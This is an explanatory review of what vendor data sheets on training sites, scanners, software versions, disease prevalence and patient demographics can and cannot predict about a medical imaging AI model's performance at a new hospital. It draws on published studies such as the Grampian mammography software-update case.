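This comparison still doesn't measure how a model's performance changes when it moves to a new site. The two rows contain different models doing different tasks, and the models tested away from their training sites may have been weaker to begin with. Averaging accuracy across tasks is also risky, since a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate when 5% of patients are ill. Comparing models with clinicians within each row is safer, because both judged the same cases. Models were 5.6 points ahead near their training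 sites and 2.2 points behind elsewhere. But the second gap is not statistically significant (P = 0.45), so the models could be equal to clinicians, somewhat better or clearly worse there. Chen and colleagues tested each gap separately but didn't test whether the two gaps differed.

The two groups' descriptions overlap, since a test in another city of the same country fits both. The two rows also cannot together contain every study, because the clinicians' average over all studies was 77.8%, higher than in either row.

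Geographic distance is also a rough proxy for the differences that affect a model. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a chest X-ray model was tested on images from a second hospital. Its AUC fell by 9.8% on images from Fujifilm machines, the make it had trained on, and by 33.5% on images from GE machines. Distance would not have predicted this gap, because both sets of images came from the same hospital.

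Chen and colleagues searched the literature through January 2024 and included studies from as far back as 2000. They warn that their sample probably underrepresents systems built on large language models. Their figures give a hospital reason to expect worse performance, on average, from a product developed elsewhere, but are too crude to use for calculating how much to lower a vendor's accuracy figure.

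### When the hospital's own data are in the training set

The training data most similar to a hospital's data comes from that hospital itself. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding such data helps. They used four public chest X-ray collections, which they treated as four hospitals, and nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding". For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second, then tested each model on new images from both hospitals. With 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels, this gave 108 settings.

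Each model's score was its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. This score is low if a model misses nearly every sick patient at one hospital, even when its average accuracy is high.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. Because a larger training set is an advantage in itself, the researchers repeated the comparison with the two-hospital training set cut to the size of the original. Adding the second hospital then lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

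Their explanation is the shortcut from the previous section. Pneumonia is marked on 6.8% of images in one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, and on 1.3% in the NIH collection. If a model trained on both relied only on recognising the hospital, it would label every MIMIC-CXR image as pneumonia and no NIH image, with these results:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Right | Wrong |
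| NIH | Wrong | Right |

Compton and colleagues divide the images into a shortcut group, which the shortcut gets right, and a leftover group, which it gets wrong. If a model gets better at recognizing pneumonia, accuracy should not fall in either group. If it uses the shortcut, accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group, which happened in 37 of the 47 harmful settings. In 44 of the 47, the worst of the four groups was a leftover one, such as NIH patients with pneumonia.

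Worst-group accuracy depends on the decision threshold, which makes the 43% figure harder to interpret. Some of the harm may come from a poorly placed threshold, since adding a hospital with few cases can lower a model's scores overall. But lower scores overall should make healthy patients at both hospitals easier to classify, so they do not readily explain why the leftover group as a whole got worse.

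A deployer who knew the disease prevalences at each hospital could have anticipated some of the harm. For most diseases, results were worse when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original one. Predictions from a regression on the prevalence ratio and the disease had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes.

But the value of the shortcut would not have been enough to predict that adding data would affect the two diseases differently. For MIMIC-CXR and NIH, the previous section's formula shows that hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.64 for an enlarged heart. Yet across the hospital pairs, adding data almost always helped with enlarged hearts and often did harm with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a model relies less on the shortcut, but they do not test this.

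#### Why equal prevalence is not always enough

As a remedy, the researchers balanced the data by removing images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence until both hospitals had the same share of cases. In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but the balanced mixture also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 settings where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made performance worse 26 times.

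The balanced mixture was worse than a single hospital in 27% of settings, but in 16% when the size of the training set was held fixed, so part of its disadvantage comes from training on less data.

There is also a theoretical reason. Suppose a pale patch on an X-ray can come either from disease or from the way one of two hospitals processes its images. Balancing makes disease equally common at both hospitals. But among images with a pale patch, those from the other hospital are still more likely to show disease, because that hospital's processing doesn't cause such patches. So knowing the hospital still helps predict disease once the model has seen the image, and a model that cannot identify the hospital with certainty may still be misled.

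Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The atelectasis models were also the least accurate at identifying the hospital, at 93% compared with 99%, which is weak evidence for this account.

The study covers only pairs of hospitals and one network design from 2017, and it includes no test at a third hospital. A fall in worst-group accuracy also doesn't show at which of the two hospitals the model got worse. The study does establish that training on a hospital's data doesn't guarantee that the model will serve all of that hospital's patients.

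Other studies found more benefit from training on data from the destination. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* reports that performance improved when some of one centre's training images were replaced with images from the other centre. Dental work in the training images affected transfer significantly, while brightness and contrast mattered less.

### Which hospitals count as similar

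A deployer usually has to judge similarity from a summary, such as the patients' age, sex and race. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, checked whether such summaries predict transfer. They trained models to predict death using data from the 12 largest hospitals in eICU, a database of American intensive-care records. They used 1,500 patients from each hospital so that larger hospitals had no advantage.

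The effect of adding a hospital's patients to the training data varied with the test hospital. One hospital's patients raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the 12 hospitals, yet differences in age, sex, race and death rates were not significantly correlated with how much performance changed when a model moved from one hospital to another.

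Comparing the patient records themselves predicted transfer better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its confidence as a measure of the distance between them. Greater distance was correlated with worse transfer, but the correlation was −0.30, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

Some of the rest is probably noise. Each test set had 400 patients, so one hospital, with a death rate of 1.9%, had about eight deaths. An AUC based on eight deaths can vary a good deal by chance, and this noise makes any true relationship look weaker, including one with demographics.

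Even a weak measure was useful for choosing training data. For one hospital, a simple model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals by this measure raised the AUC to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of the same size from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The helpful and harmful additions each came from three hospitals, so a data sheet that gave only the number of sites would not have distinguished them. But the effect depended on the type of model. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals.

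A hospital's type may predict transfer better than its patients' demographics. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* compares training strategies for five academic and two community hospitals. Training on all seven raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 for both types. Models first trained only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05, but there were only two such hospitals and the difference is well within the spread. It is clearer that fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data consistently worsened performance at the academic hospitals.

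### Why a longer list can still help

Pooling data from many hospitals often works, even if similarity matters more than the number of sites. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The study predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis using intensive-care records from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American sources. A model trained on three sources and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best model trained on any one of the three. Pooling spared the developer from having to know which source was most suitable, though it did not produce a better model than training on that source alone.

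On this account, a long list helps because it is more likely to include a hospital like the deployer's. If one hospital in ten is similar, a training site chosen at random has a 10% chance of being a match. Five sites have a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 have an 88% chance. The calculation assumes that the developer picked the sites independently. Twenty hospitals in one chain, with the same machines and routines, may offer little more variety than one.

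Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a model trained across many of the 208 hospitals in eICU transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's data. Rockenschaub and colleagues use the same idea to explain this result. With so many hospitals in training, almost every test hospital probably resembled at least one of them.

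The average hides large differences between cases, as these results from Rockenschaub and colleagues show:

| Task and test source | AUC, trained on the same source | AUC, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Swiss | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, American (MIMIC) | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Swiss | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury, Dutch | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis, American (eICU) | 0.741 | 0.711 |
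| Sepsis, American (MIMIC) | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Five of the six drops were between about 0.03 and 0.05. The sixth was 0.143, for the kidney model at the Swiss source, even though the training data included another European source and the Swiss results for death gave little sign of such a large drop. The pooled models also often overestimated risk, so a hospital would have had to recalibrate them even where they still ranked patients well by risk.

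These researchers' eICU sepsis model fell well short of what was possible on MIMIC, even though its AUC was slightly higher there (about 0.77) than on its own data (about 0.75). A model trained on MIMIC reached about 0.82 on the same data. A deployer who got only the first two figures from a vendor would mistake a test on easier patients for evidence of robustness.

*Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts on MRI, shows how little a hospital can infer from the number of training sites about how well a model will perform there. The study left out each centre in turn and trained on all the others, so the number of training centres stayed the same. With one type of MRI image, the average AUC at the omitted centre was 0.74, but individual centres ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. With the other type, the average was 0.71 and the range was 0.51 to 0.88. Small test sets at some centres may have widened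 these ranges, and a hospital with equally few cases would find it just as hard to tell whether a low score was due to chance or a poor model.

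## What a list of scanners and software versions predicts

A deployer can learn more directly from a list of scanners than from a list of hospitals what kind of images a model was trained on. But the list can still leave out the difference that matters, because two machines of the same make can produce different images, and so can a single machine before and after a software update.

### How equipment changes an image

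A mammography machine sends X-rays through the breast to a detector, which turns them into a grid of numbers. Detectors differ in material and pixel size. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* that Hologic and Siemens detectors use amorphous selenium, while GE detectors use caesium iodide and have larger pixels.

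A higher dose also makes the image less noisy, but the longer exposure gives the patient more time to move and blur it. Many machines have a grid that blocks scattered rays, and the shape of the compression paddle affects how breast thickness varies across the image.

The machine's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to make the image easier for people to read. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, explain that AI companies mostly work with these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. A model therefore depends on processing choices that engineers made for radiologists.

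Radiologists may not notice a change that affects the model, so a hospital can't rely on their impression that the images look the same as before. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with 11 models from a public competition, and with a combination of those models, on 28,278 mammograms. When X-ray exposure rose by one standard deviation, the combined model's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' showed no significant change. Greater breast compression slightly lowered the radiologists' specificity but not the combined model's.

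### Same make, different recall rate

Google trained its mammography system on images from many places, screening sites and makes of machine. When Kelly and colleagues tested it on stored British images, it performed about equally well on those from Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But among the Hologic images, it recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 cases from a newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of the 77,840 from the older Lorad Selenia.

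A deployer comparing only manufacturers would have missed this. In the stored images from the two London services that later ran the silent trial, Hologic machines accounted for 100% of cases at one and 88% at the other. The manufacturers appeared to match closely, but the system's initial recall rates in the trial, which covered 12 screening sites, were 11.3% and 12.3%. These rates are close to the newer model's 10.9%, so a switch to newer machines could explain much of the rise.

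That comparison is rough because the team set a separate threshold for each service and other things had changed since 2016. Kelly and colleagues also mention differences in the mix of cases. Human readers had become more specific, which widened the gap between them and the system but could not have changed the system's scores. The team wanted the system to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, but after the team adjusted the thresholds, the system met this target at only one of the two services.

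A test in the Scottish region of Grampian gives cleaner evidence about software, because the machines and the AI product stayed the same. The test ran Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored images of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the only model Grampian used.

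At Kheiron's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% whom the screening service recalled. Its AUC was 0.95, so it still ranked the cases well. When Kheiron calculated a new threshold for Grampian, the researchers noticed that the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each on a different date. Each date matched a software update on that machine. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. A sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation, because the dates differed and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed.

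Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. On images not used to set them, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, which removed most of the false alarms, and its sensitivity fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of women, less than half Mia's new rate, and caught 86.1% of the cancers.

Mackenzie and colleagues cite this case and say recalls rose about fourfold, though the monthly figures suggest about threefold. They identify the update as version 1.10.0.412 of the workstation software, whereas the Grampian researchers recorded a change from 1.7 to 1.8. These numbers may refer to different components. A version number in a data sheet is useful only if the vendor and the hospital use it to refer to the same software.

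Hologic's notes for version 1.10.0.412 mention a higher dose for small breasts and optional changes to how the breast's edge and implants look. A hospital reading them would have had little reason to expect the recall rate to triple.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports much more reassuring results for Kheiron's system. For every make of machine and every site, a simulated pairing of the system with a human reader was at least non-inferior to two human readers on every measure. But the study tested the pair, so the human reader's decisions could have offset some of the system's false alarms. The results are also grouped by make, which can hide differences between models or software versions of the same make.

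### Training data and threshold-setting data

Training data determines how a model scores an image, but the vendor uses another set of images, often smaller, to choose the threshold applied to that score. A data sheet may not list the two sets separately. A model trained on images from every make of scanner can still have a threshold that suits only one make.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) took three existing AI systems and varied only the images used to set the threshold. The images came from GE and Philips machines in three Swedish regions, and the researchers chose each threshold to match the cancer detection of two radiologists. The table gives the range across the three systems, relative to a threshold set on images from the make of machine the system would be used with.

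| Threshold set on | System used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

A 442% increase means that more than five times as many healthy women were flagged. The models did not change, so the training data cannot explain any of these differences in results between a right and a wrong threshold.

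The direction of the error can also differ between products. In Sweden, a threshold set on GE images was too lenient for Philips images, but the shared threshold in St. Gallen was too strict for them.

As with training data, it matters which machines supplied the positive and negative cases used to set the threshold. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold on cancers from GE machines and healthy women from Philips machines, then applied it to the ordinary mixture, false positives rose by 59% to 137%. When they used recent cancers and older images of healthy women, false positives rose by 87% to 130%, which they attribute mainly to changes over the years in machine models and software versions. A data sheet entry such as "threshold set on GE and Philips images from 2008 to 2019" could describe a good threshold or either of these bad ones.

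A system trained on images from several manufacturers' machines can rank examinations about equally well on each and still have different error rates at the same threshold. Transpara, a commercial system trained on images from Siemens, Hologic, GE and Philips machines, is an example. Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, tested it on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic machines. At a single threshold, however, Transpara flagged 13.6% of healthy women on Siemens machines and 10.3% on Hologic machines. It also caught 90.1% of cancers on Siemens machines and 81.8% on Hologic machines, but the Hologic group had only 33 cancers, so that difference could be due to chance.

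### How much variety a manufacturer's name covers

Mackenzie and colleagues asked British medical physics departments for the settings of their mammography machines and received data on 498 machines, recorded between January 2023 and February 2024. The settings came from the image header, the data stored with each image that records how the machine made it.

| Machine model | Machines | Workstation software versions | Processing versions or settings |
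|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

The four manufacturers' names therefore cover 36 combinations of model and software version, before counting differences in processing or dose. The seven Fujifilm machines belonged to five screening units, each with its own processing settings. One Siemens site used processing that was named after the site and appeared nowhere else in the audit. Siemens engineers can also set the dose at a hospital's request. Only about a third of the Siemens machines used the standard dose, and doses ranged from 80% to 150% of it.

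Even the software version does not fully determine the settings. On 26 Hologic machines that one department had tested since 2011, the header field for processing and related settings grew from 11 entries in the oldest software to 145 in the newest. Within a group of similar versions, there were up to five different combinations of values. The machines ran between two and six versions at any one time. One version lasted ten years, and some others only one or two.

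The audit did not run any AI on clinical images, so it cannot show which of these differences affect a model. Mackenzie and colleagues think some updates probably leave the images unchanged. A hospital whose software version is missing from a data sheet has reason to test the product, but much less reason to expect it to fail than the Grampian case alone might suggest.

### When the list did predict failure

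An equipment list is most informative when the training data came from a single kind of machine. Hickman and colleagues trained models to recognise dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram. They trained one model only on Hologic images and another only on GE images, with 2,169 women in each training set.

The Hologic model had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The GE model scored 0.97 on GE images but 0.63 and 0.68 on the other two makes. Five more Hologic models, each trained on different women, all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so chance differences in the training data are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

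A deployer could have predicted from the list of makes that performance would fall on the other machines. The type of detector would have been more informative, since Hologic and Siemens both use amorphous selenium and GE does not. But the manufacturers also process their images differently, and Hickman and colleagues could not separate the effects of detector type and image processing. A model trained on equal shares of all three makes, with the same total number of women, did best overall, though it did worse on GE images than on Siemens ones.

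De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a similar gap and how they closed it. Their system uses a three-dimensional scan of the retina to recommend how urgently an eye patient needs a specialist. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, such as retinal layers and fluid, and a second network uses only this map to make the recommendation.

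The researchers trained both networks on scans from one make of scanner, Topcon. On new Topcon scans, 5.5% of the recommendations were wrong, compared with 46.6% on scans from a Heidelberg machine. Tissue looked different on the Heidelberg scans, and the mapping network labeled some of the differences as extra retinal layers.

To fix this, the team outlined the tissues on 152 Heidelberg scans and retrained the mapping network on scans from both machines, leaving the referral network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. The team had trained the referral network on 14,884 scans with a known correct referral and needed no more for the new machine, because a correct tissue map means the same thing whichever scanner it came from.

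The disclosure "trained on Topcon scans" would have given a hospital with Heidelberg machines good reason to expect failure, but no way to predict how bad it would be. In a smaller trial with 61 scans from a third make, Zeiss, the original system made errors on 16.4%. Retraining on 6 outlined scans reduced this to 9.8%, a difference of four scans. Both makes were absent from the training data, yet the original system's error rate was almost three times as high on Heidelberg scans as on Zeiss scans. The researchers had picked the Heidelberg machine partly because its scans looked so different. Even retinal models trained in the same way can perform differently on an unseen camera, which makes the size of a failure even harder to predict.

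The system used five copies of the mapping network, which produced strongly conflicting maps on the Heidelberg scans. A hospital could use such disagreement as a warning sign, since it can be checked without knowing any diagnoses.

### Whether the type of imaging helps predict the drop

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares scanner effects across types of imaging. The researchers divided each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained small networks on one group, and tested them on both. AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The researchers suggest that CT scanners are more standardised, whereas MRI operators can change several settings that alter the contrast between tissues.

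The averages make the type of imaging look more predictive than it is. X-ray had only one dataset and MRI had two. A single result accounts for most of the average drop for MRI, which would be 0.034 without it. The table shows the MRI and X-ray results, along with one of the CT tasks. Its last column gives the AUC of a model trained and tested on the other scanner group.

| Task and training scanners | Same group | Other group | Other group, model trained there |
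|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | 0.692 |
| Prostate MRI, not Siemens | 0.692 | 0.657 | 0.791 |
| Breast MRI, GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.791 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-ray, make "3" | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.917 |
| Chest X-ray, make "5" | 0.917 | 0.801 | 0.898 |
| Lung nodules on CT, GE | 0.932 | 0.900 | 0.943 |
| Lung nodules on CT, not GE | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.932 |

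The prostate model trained on Siemens scans fell to chance on other scanners, while the one trained on other scanners lost only 0.035 on Siemens scans. The difference between the two models is smaller than these drops suggest because the Siemens scans were easier, as the last column shows. On Siemens scans, the model trained on other scanners scored 0.134 below the Siemens-trained model, which reached 0.791. On the other scanners, the Siemens-trained model scored 0.187 below the model trained on them. A vendor that reports only the drop between its own scanners and a new one can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

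By this fairer comparison, the breast MRI models fell short by 0.027 and 0.040, about the same as the lung CT models. The prostate models did much worse than either. A deployer would learn more from results on the same task than from an average for MRI. The results varied considerably between training runs, and the scanner groups contained different patients, so differences between scanners may not explain all of these gaps.

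### Scanners and laboratories in pathology

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which a laboratory can scan into a computer. Researchers can scan one slide on several machines to compare the scanners while the patient, tissue and stain stay the same. This is rarely practical with X-rays, because each extra image exposes the patient to more radiation.

An early comparison, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), tested models that find dividing cells in breast tumours. It used 200 cases and four scanners, with different tumours for training and testing. It scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the dividing cells and raises few false alarms. Models trained on the scanner used for testing averaged 0.683, and models trained on one other scanner averaged 0.325. A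 standard measure of the distance between two sets of images did not reflect these drops, whereas Shen and colleagues had found a measure of this general kind to be a weak guide to transfer between hospitals.

Many newer pathology tools build on foundation models trained on slides. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) presents PathoROB, a benchmark of how strongly such models respond to non-biological features, such as laboratory procedures and scanner hardware. All 20 models it tested had robustness problems. The slides came from 34 medical centres, so the results reflect differences in preparation as well as in scanners.

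Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) focus on the scanner in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. Work that scanned identical slides on different devices, summarised in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), found that calibration shifted with the scanner even when AUC remained largely stable. Mammography shows the same pattern, but here differences between patients cannot be the cause because the slides were identical. Neither model size nor the scale of training reliably predicted robustness. A vendor's statement that its tool builds on a model trained on a huge number of slides is therefore weak evidence that the tool will work reliably with a new scanner.

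Further training can reduce the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied one method to ten models and raised their average PathoROB robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other tasks also improved. A data sheet that lists only the original slides would not show this difference between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model.

### How detailed an equipment list needs to be

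A list of scanner manufacturers is useful mainly when the deployer's manufacturer is missing from it. If the manufacturer is listed, the deployer still needs to know the machine model, detector type, software version, processing settings and dose range. The deployer also needs the numbers of positive and negative cases for each configuration, with dates, given separately for training and for threshold setting. In the Grampian case, a table of these details would have shown that Kheiron had no threshold-setting images from the Selenia Dimensions.

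A vendor could compile much of this from the headers of its own images, and a hospital could do the same and compare the two. Mackenzie and colleagues note that headers can be incomplete or wrong, and that each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different place, often as a string of letters and numbers with no key. To avoid decoding every setting, the vendor could instead report its recall rate and AUC for each machine model and software version in its tests. Kelly and colleagues found the difference between the two Hologic models by grouping their results this way.

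Moving the threshold helps when the model still ranks cases well on the new equipment, as in London and Grampian. It could not have fixed the Hologic density model on GE images or the Siemens prostate model on other scanners, because both ranked cases at or near chance. It also could not have corrected the extra layers in the retinal maps. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate drift, but say that a substantial change in how machines acquire images may require retraining.

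Setting a threshold can take more data than retraining. To set one for Grampian, Kheiron received 16,204 screening examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer. It then received 35 more cancers because too few of the first 200 came from after the software update. De Fauw and colleagues retrained their mapping network with 152 scans from the new machine, though experts had to outline the tissues on them. Setting a screening threshold takes so many examinations because cancer is rare. At Grampian's rate of about 8 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a service would have to screen roughly 25,000 women to find 200 cancers.

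A hospital whose machines have just received an update cannot wait that long. Unless it can simulate the new images in advance, it will probably have to do what the London team did and adjust the threshold according to the recall rate. This can bring the number of recalls back to normal within weeks, but the hospital still won't know whether the model is recalling the right women.

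## What patient populations, disease frequency and labelling practice predict

A data sheet may also describe the patients in the training data, how many of them had the disease, and who or what decided that they had it. A deployer can use the disease frequency to calculate how often a positive result will be right, but the calculation depends on an assumption that often fails. Descriptions of patients and labels support only rougher predictions.

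### How often a positive result is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In a group with prevalence *p*, the model correctly flags a share of sensitivity × *p* and wrongly flags a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Therefore

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a pneumonia model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The table shows its expected results for 10,000 patients at the prevalences that Zech and colleagues recorded for Mount Sinai and the NIH.

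| Prevalence | Patients with pneumonia | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | 3,420 | 3,078 | 658 | 82% |
| 1.2% | 120 | 108 | 988 | 10% |

A doctor at the first hospital can mostly trust a positive result, but at the second hospital nine out of ten positive results are false alarms. When a disease is rare, the PPV depends mainly on specificity. At 1.2% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 would only increase the PPV to 11%, whereas raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 would increase it to 52%. A vendor's PPV is therefore of little use to a hospital with a different prevalence, which should recalculate the PPV using its own prevalence.

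### When the mix of disease changes

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over from the vendor's test to the deployer's hospital. This is reasonable if the model's inputs for patients with the disease are much the same at both places, and so are its inputs for patients without it. But a clinic where a disease is rarer may also see milder cases.

In an invented example, a model catches 95% of severe pneumonia cases and 70% of mild ones. It correctly clears 95% of people with healthy lungs and 70% of people with some other lung disease. At the vendor's test hospital, 80% of the pneumonia cases are severe and 80% of the people without pneumonia have healthy lungs. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

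At an outpatient clinic with 1.2% prevalence, perhaps only 20% of cases are severe, and 96% of the people without pneumonia have healthy lungs. Sensitivity falls to 0.75 and specificity rises to 0.94. Among 10,000 patients, the model misses 30 cases instead of the expected 12, and raises 593 false alarms instead of 988. The PPV is 13%, slightly higher than the PPV expected from the vendor's figures, so a clinic that checked only its positive results would not notice the extra missed cases.

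In published tests, specificity often falls on external data. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports losses of up to 24%, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* gives a more extreme case. A network trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, had an average sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.79 across six labels on new CheXpert images. With the same thresholds on MIMIC-CXR images from Boston, sensitivity was 0.90 and specificity was 0.32. At a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value would be about 30% on the CheXpert images and 13% on the MIMIC-CXR images. The AUC also fell from 0.83 to 0.56, so new thresholds could not have solved the problem.

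The mix of diseases matters even more when a model has to choose among many diagnoses. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model on 41,290 cases to choose among 419 skin conditions, then tested it on about 2,400 cases from Stanford, which had supplied none of the training data. The model's top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 71% to 74% of the Stanford cases.

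Acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were more common in the training data than at Stanford, where skin infections were more common. When the researchers selected Stanford cases to match the training mix, the model's accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points on photographs taken by clinicians and by 8.4 points on those taken by patients. The accuracy of Stanford's dermatologists did not depend significantly on the type of condition, which makes it less likely that the conditions common in training are simply easier to diagnose. As in Chen and colleagues' review, comparing the model with clinicians helps to show whether its errors come from hard cases or from a weak model.

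With a list of training cases by diagnosis, Stanford would have known to expect the problem with infections. The list would also have helped Stanford correct it, because recalibrating the model's scores on a fifth of the Stanford cases raised accuracy by 4 points for clinicians' photographs and 8 for patients'. A condition missing from the list altogether is a worse sign. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-imaging competition, a measure that counts each diagnosis equally, fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult.

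### Whether a small share of the training data means worse results

Many data sheets give the share of women, older people or ethnic groups in the training data, and it seems natural to expect worse results for a group with a small share. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) tested this. The researchers trained networks on NIH chest X-rays to detect 14 diseases, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They kept the size of the training set the same, with equal numbers of images for men and women for each disease, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

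Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and networks trained only on women did worse on men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced training. Balanced training did about as well on each sex as training on that sex alone. The pattern also held for two other network designs and for the CheXpert dataset. Because the researchers changed only the share of each sex, this is good evidence that the share itself can affect performance.

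The subgroup results in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* show that a group's share of ordinary training data is a poor guide to how well a network performs on that group. Each cell gives a group's share of the collection, followed by the AUC of a network trained on that collection.

| Group | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
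| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |

The paper concludes that performance closely follows representation in the training data. The low AUC for older patients in the NIH collection fits that conclusion, but the PadChest results do not. Women are the majority in PadChest, yet the network did worse on them than on men. People aged 65 and over make up nearly two thirds of the collection, but their AUC was 0.142 below that of the middle age group, which is half as large. Older patients may have several conditions at once, which would make their X-rays harder to read however many such patients the training data includes.

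Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found a racial disparity that hardly depended on the training data. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly classified as healthy 20% of all patients who had some finding. For Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers tested each model on the other collection, the rates were still 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, although Black patients supplied 7% of the CheXpert images and 19% of the MIMIC-CXR ones.

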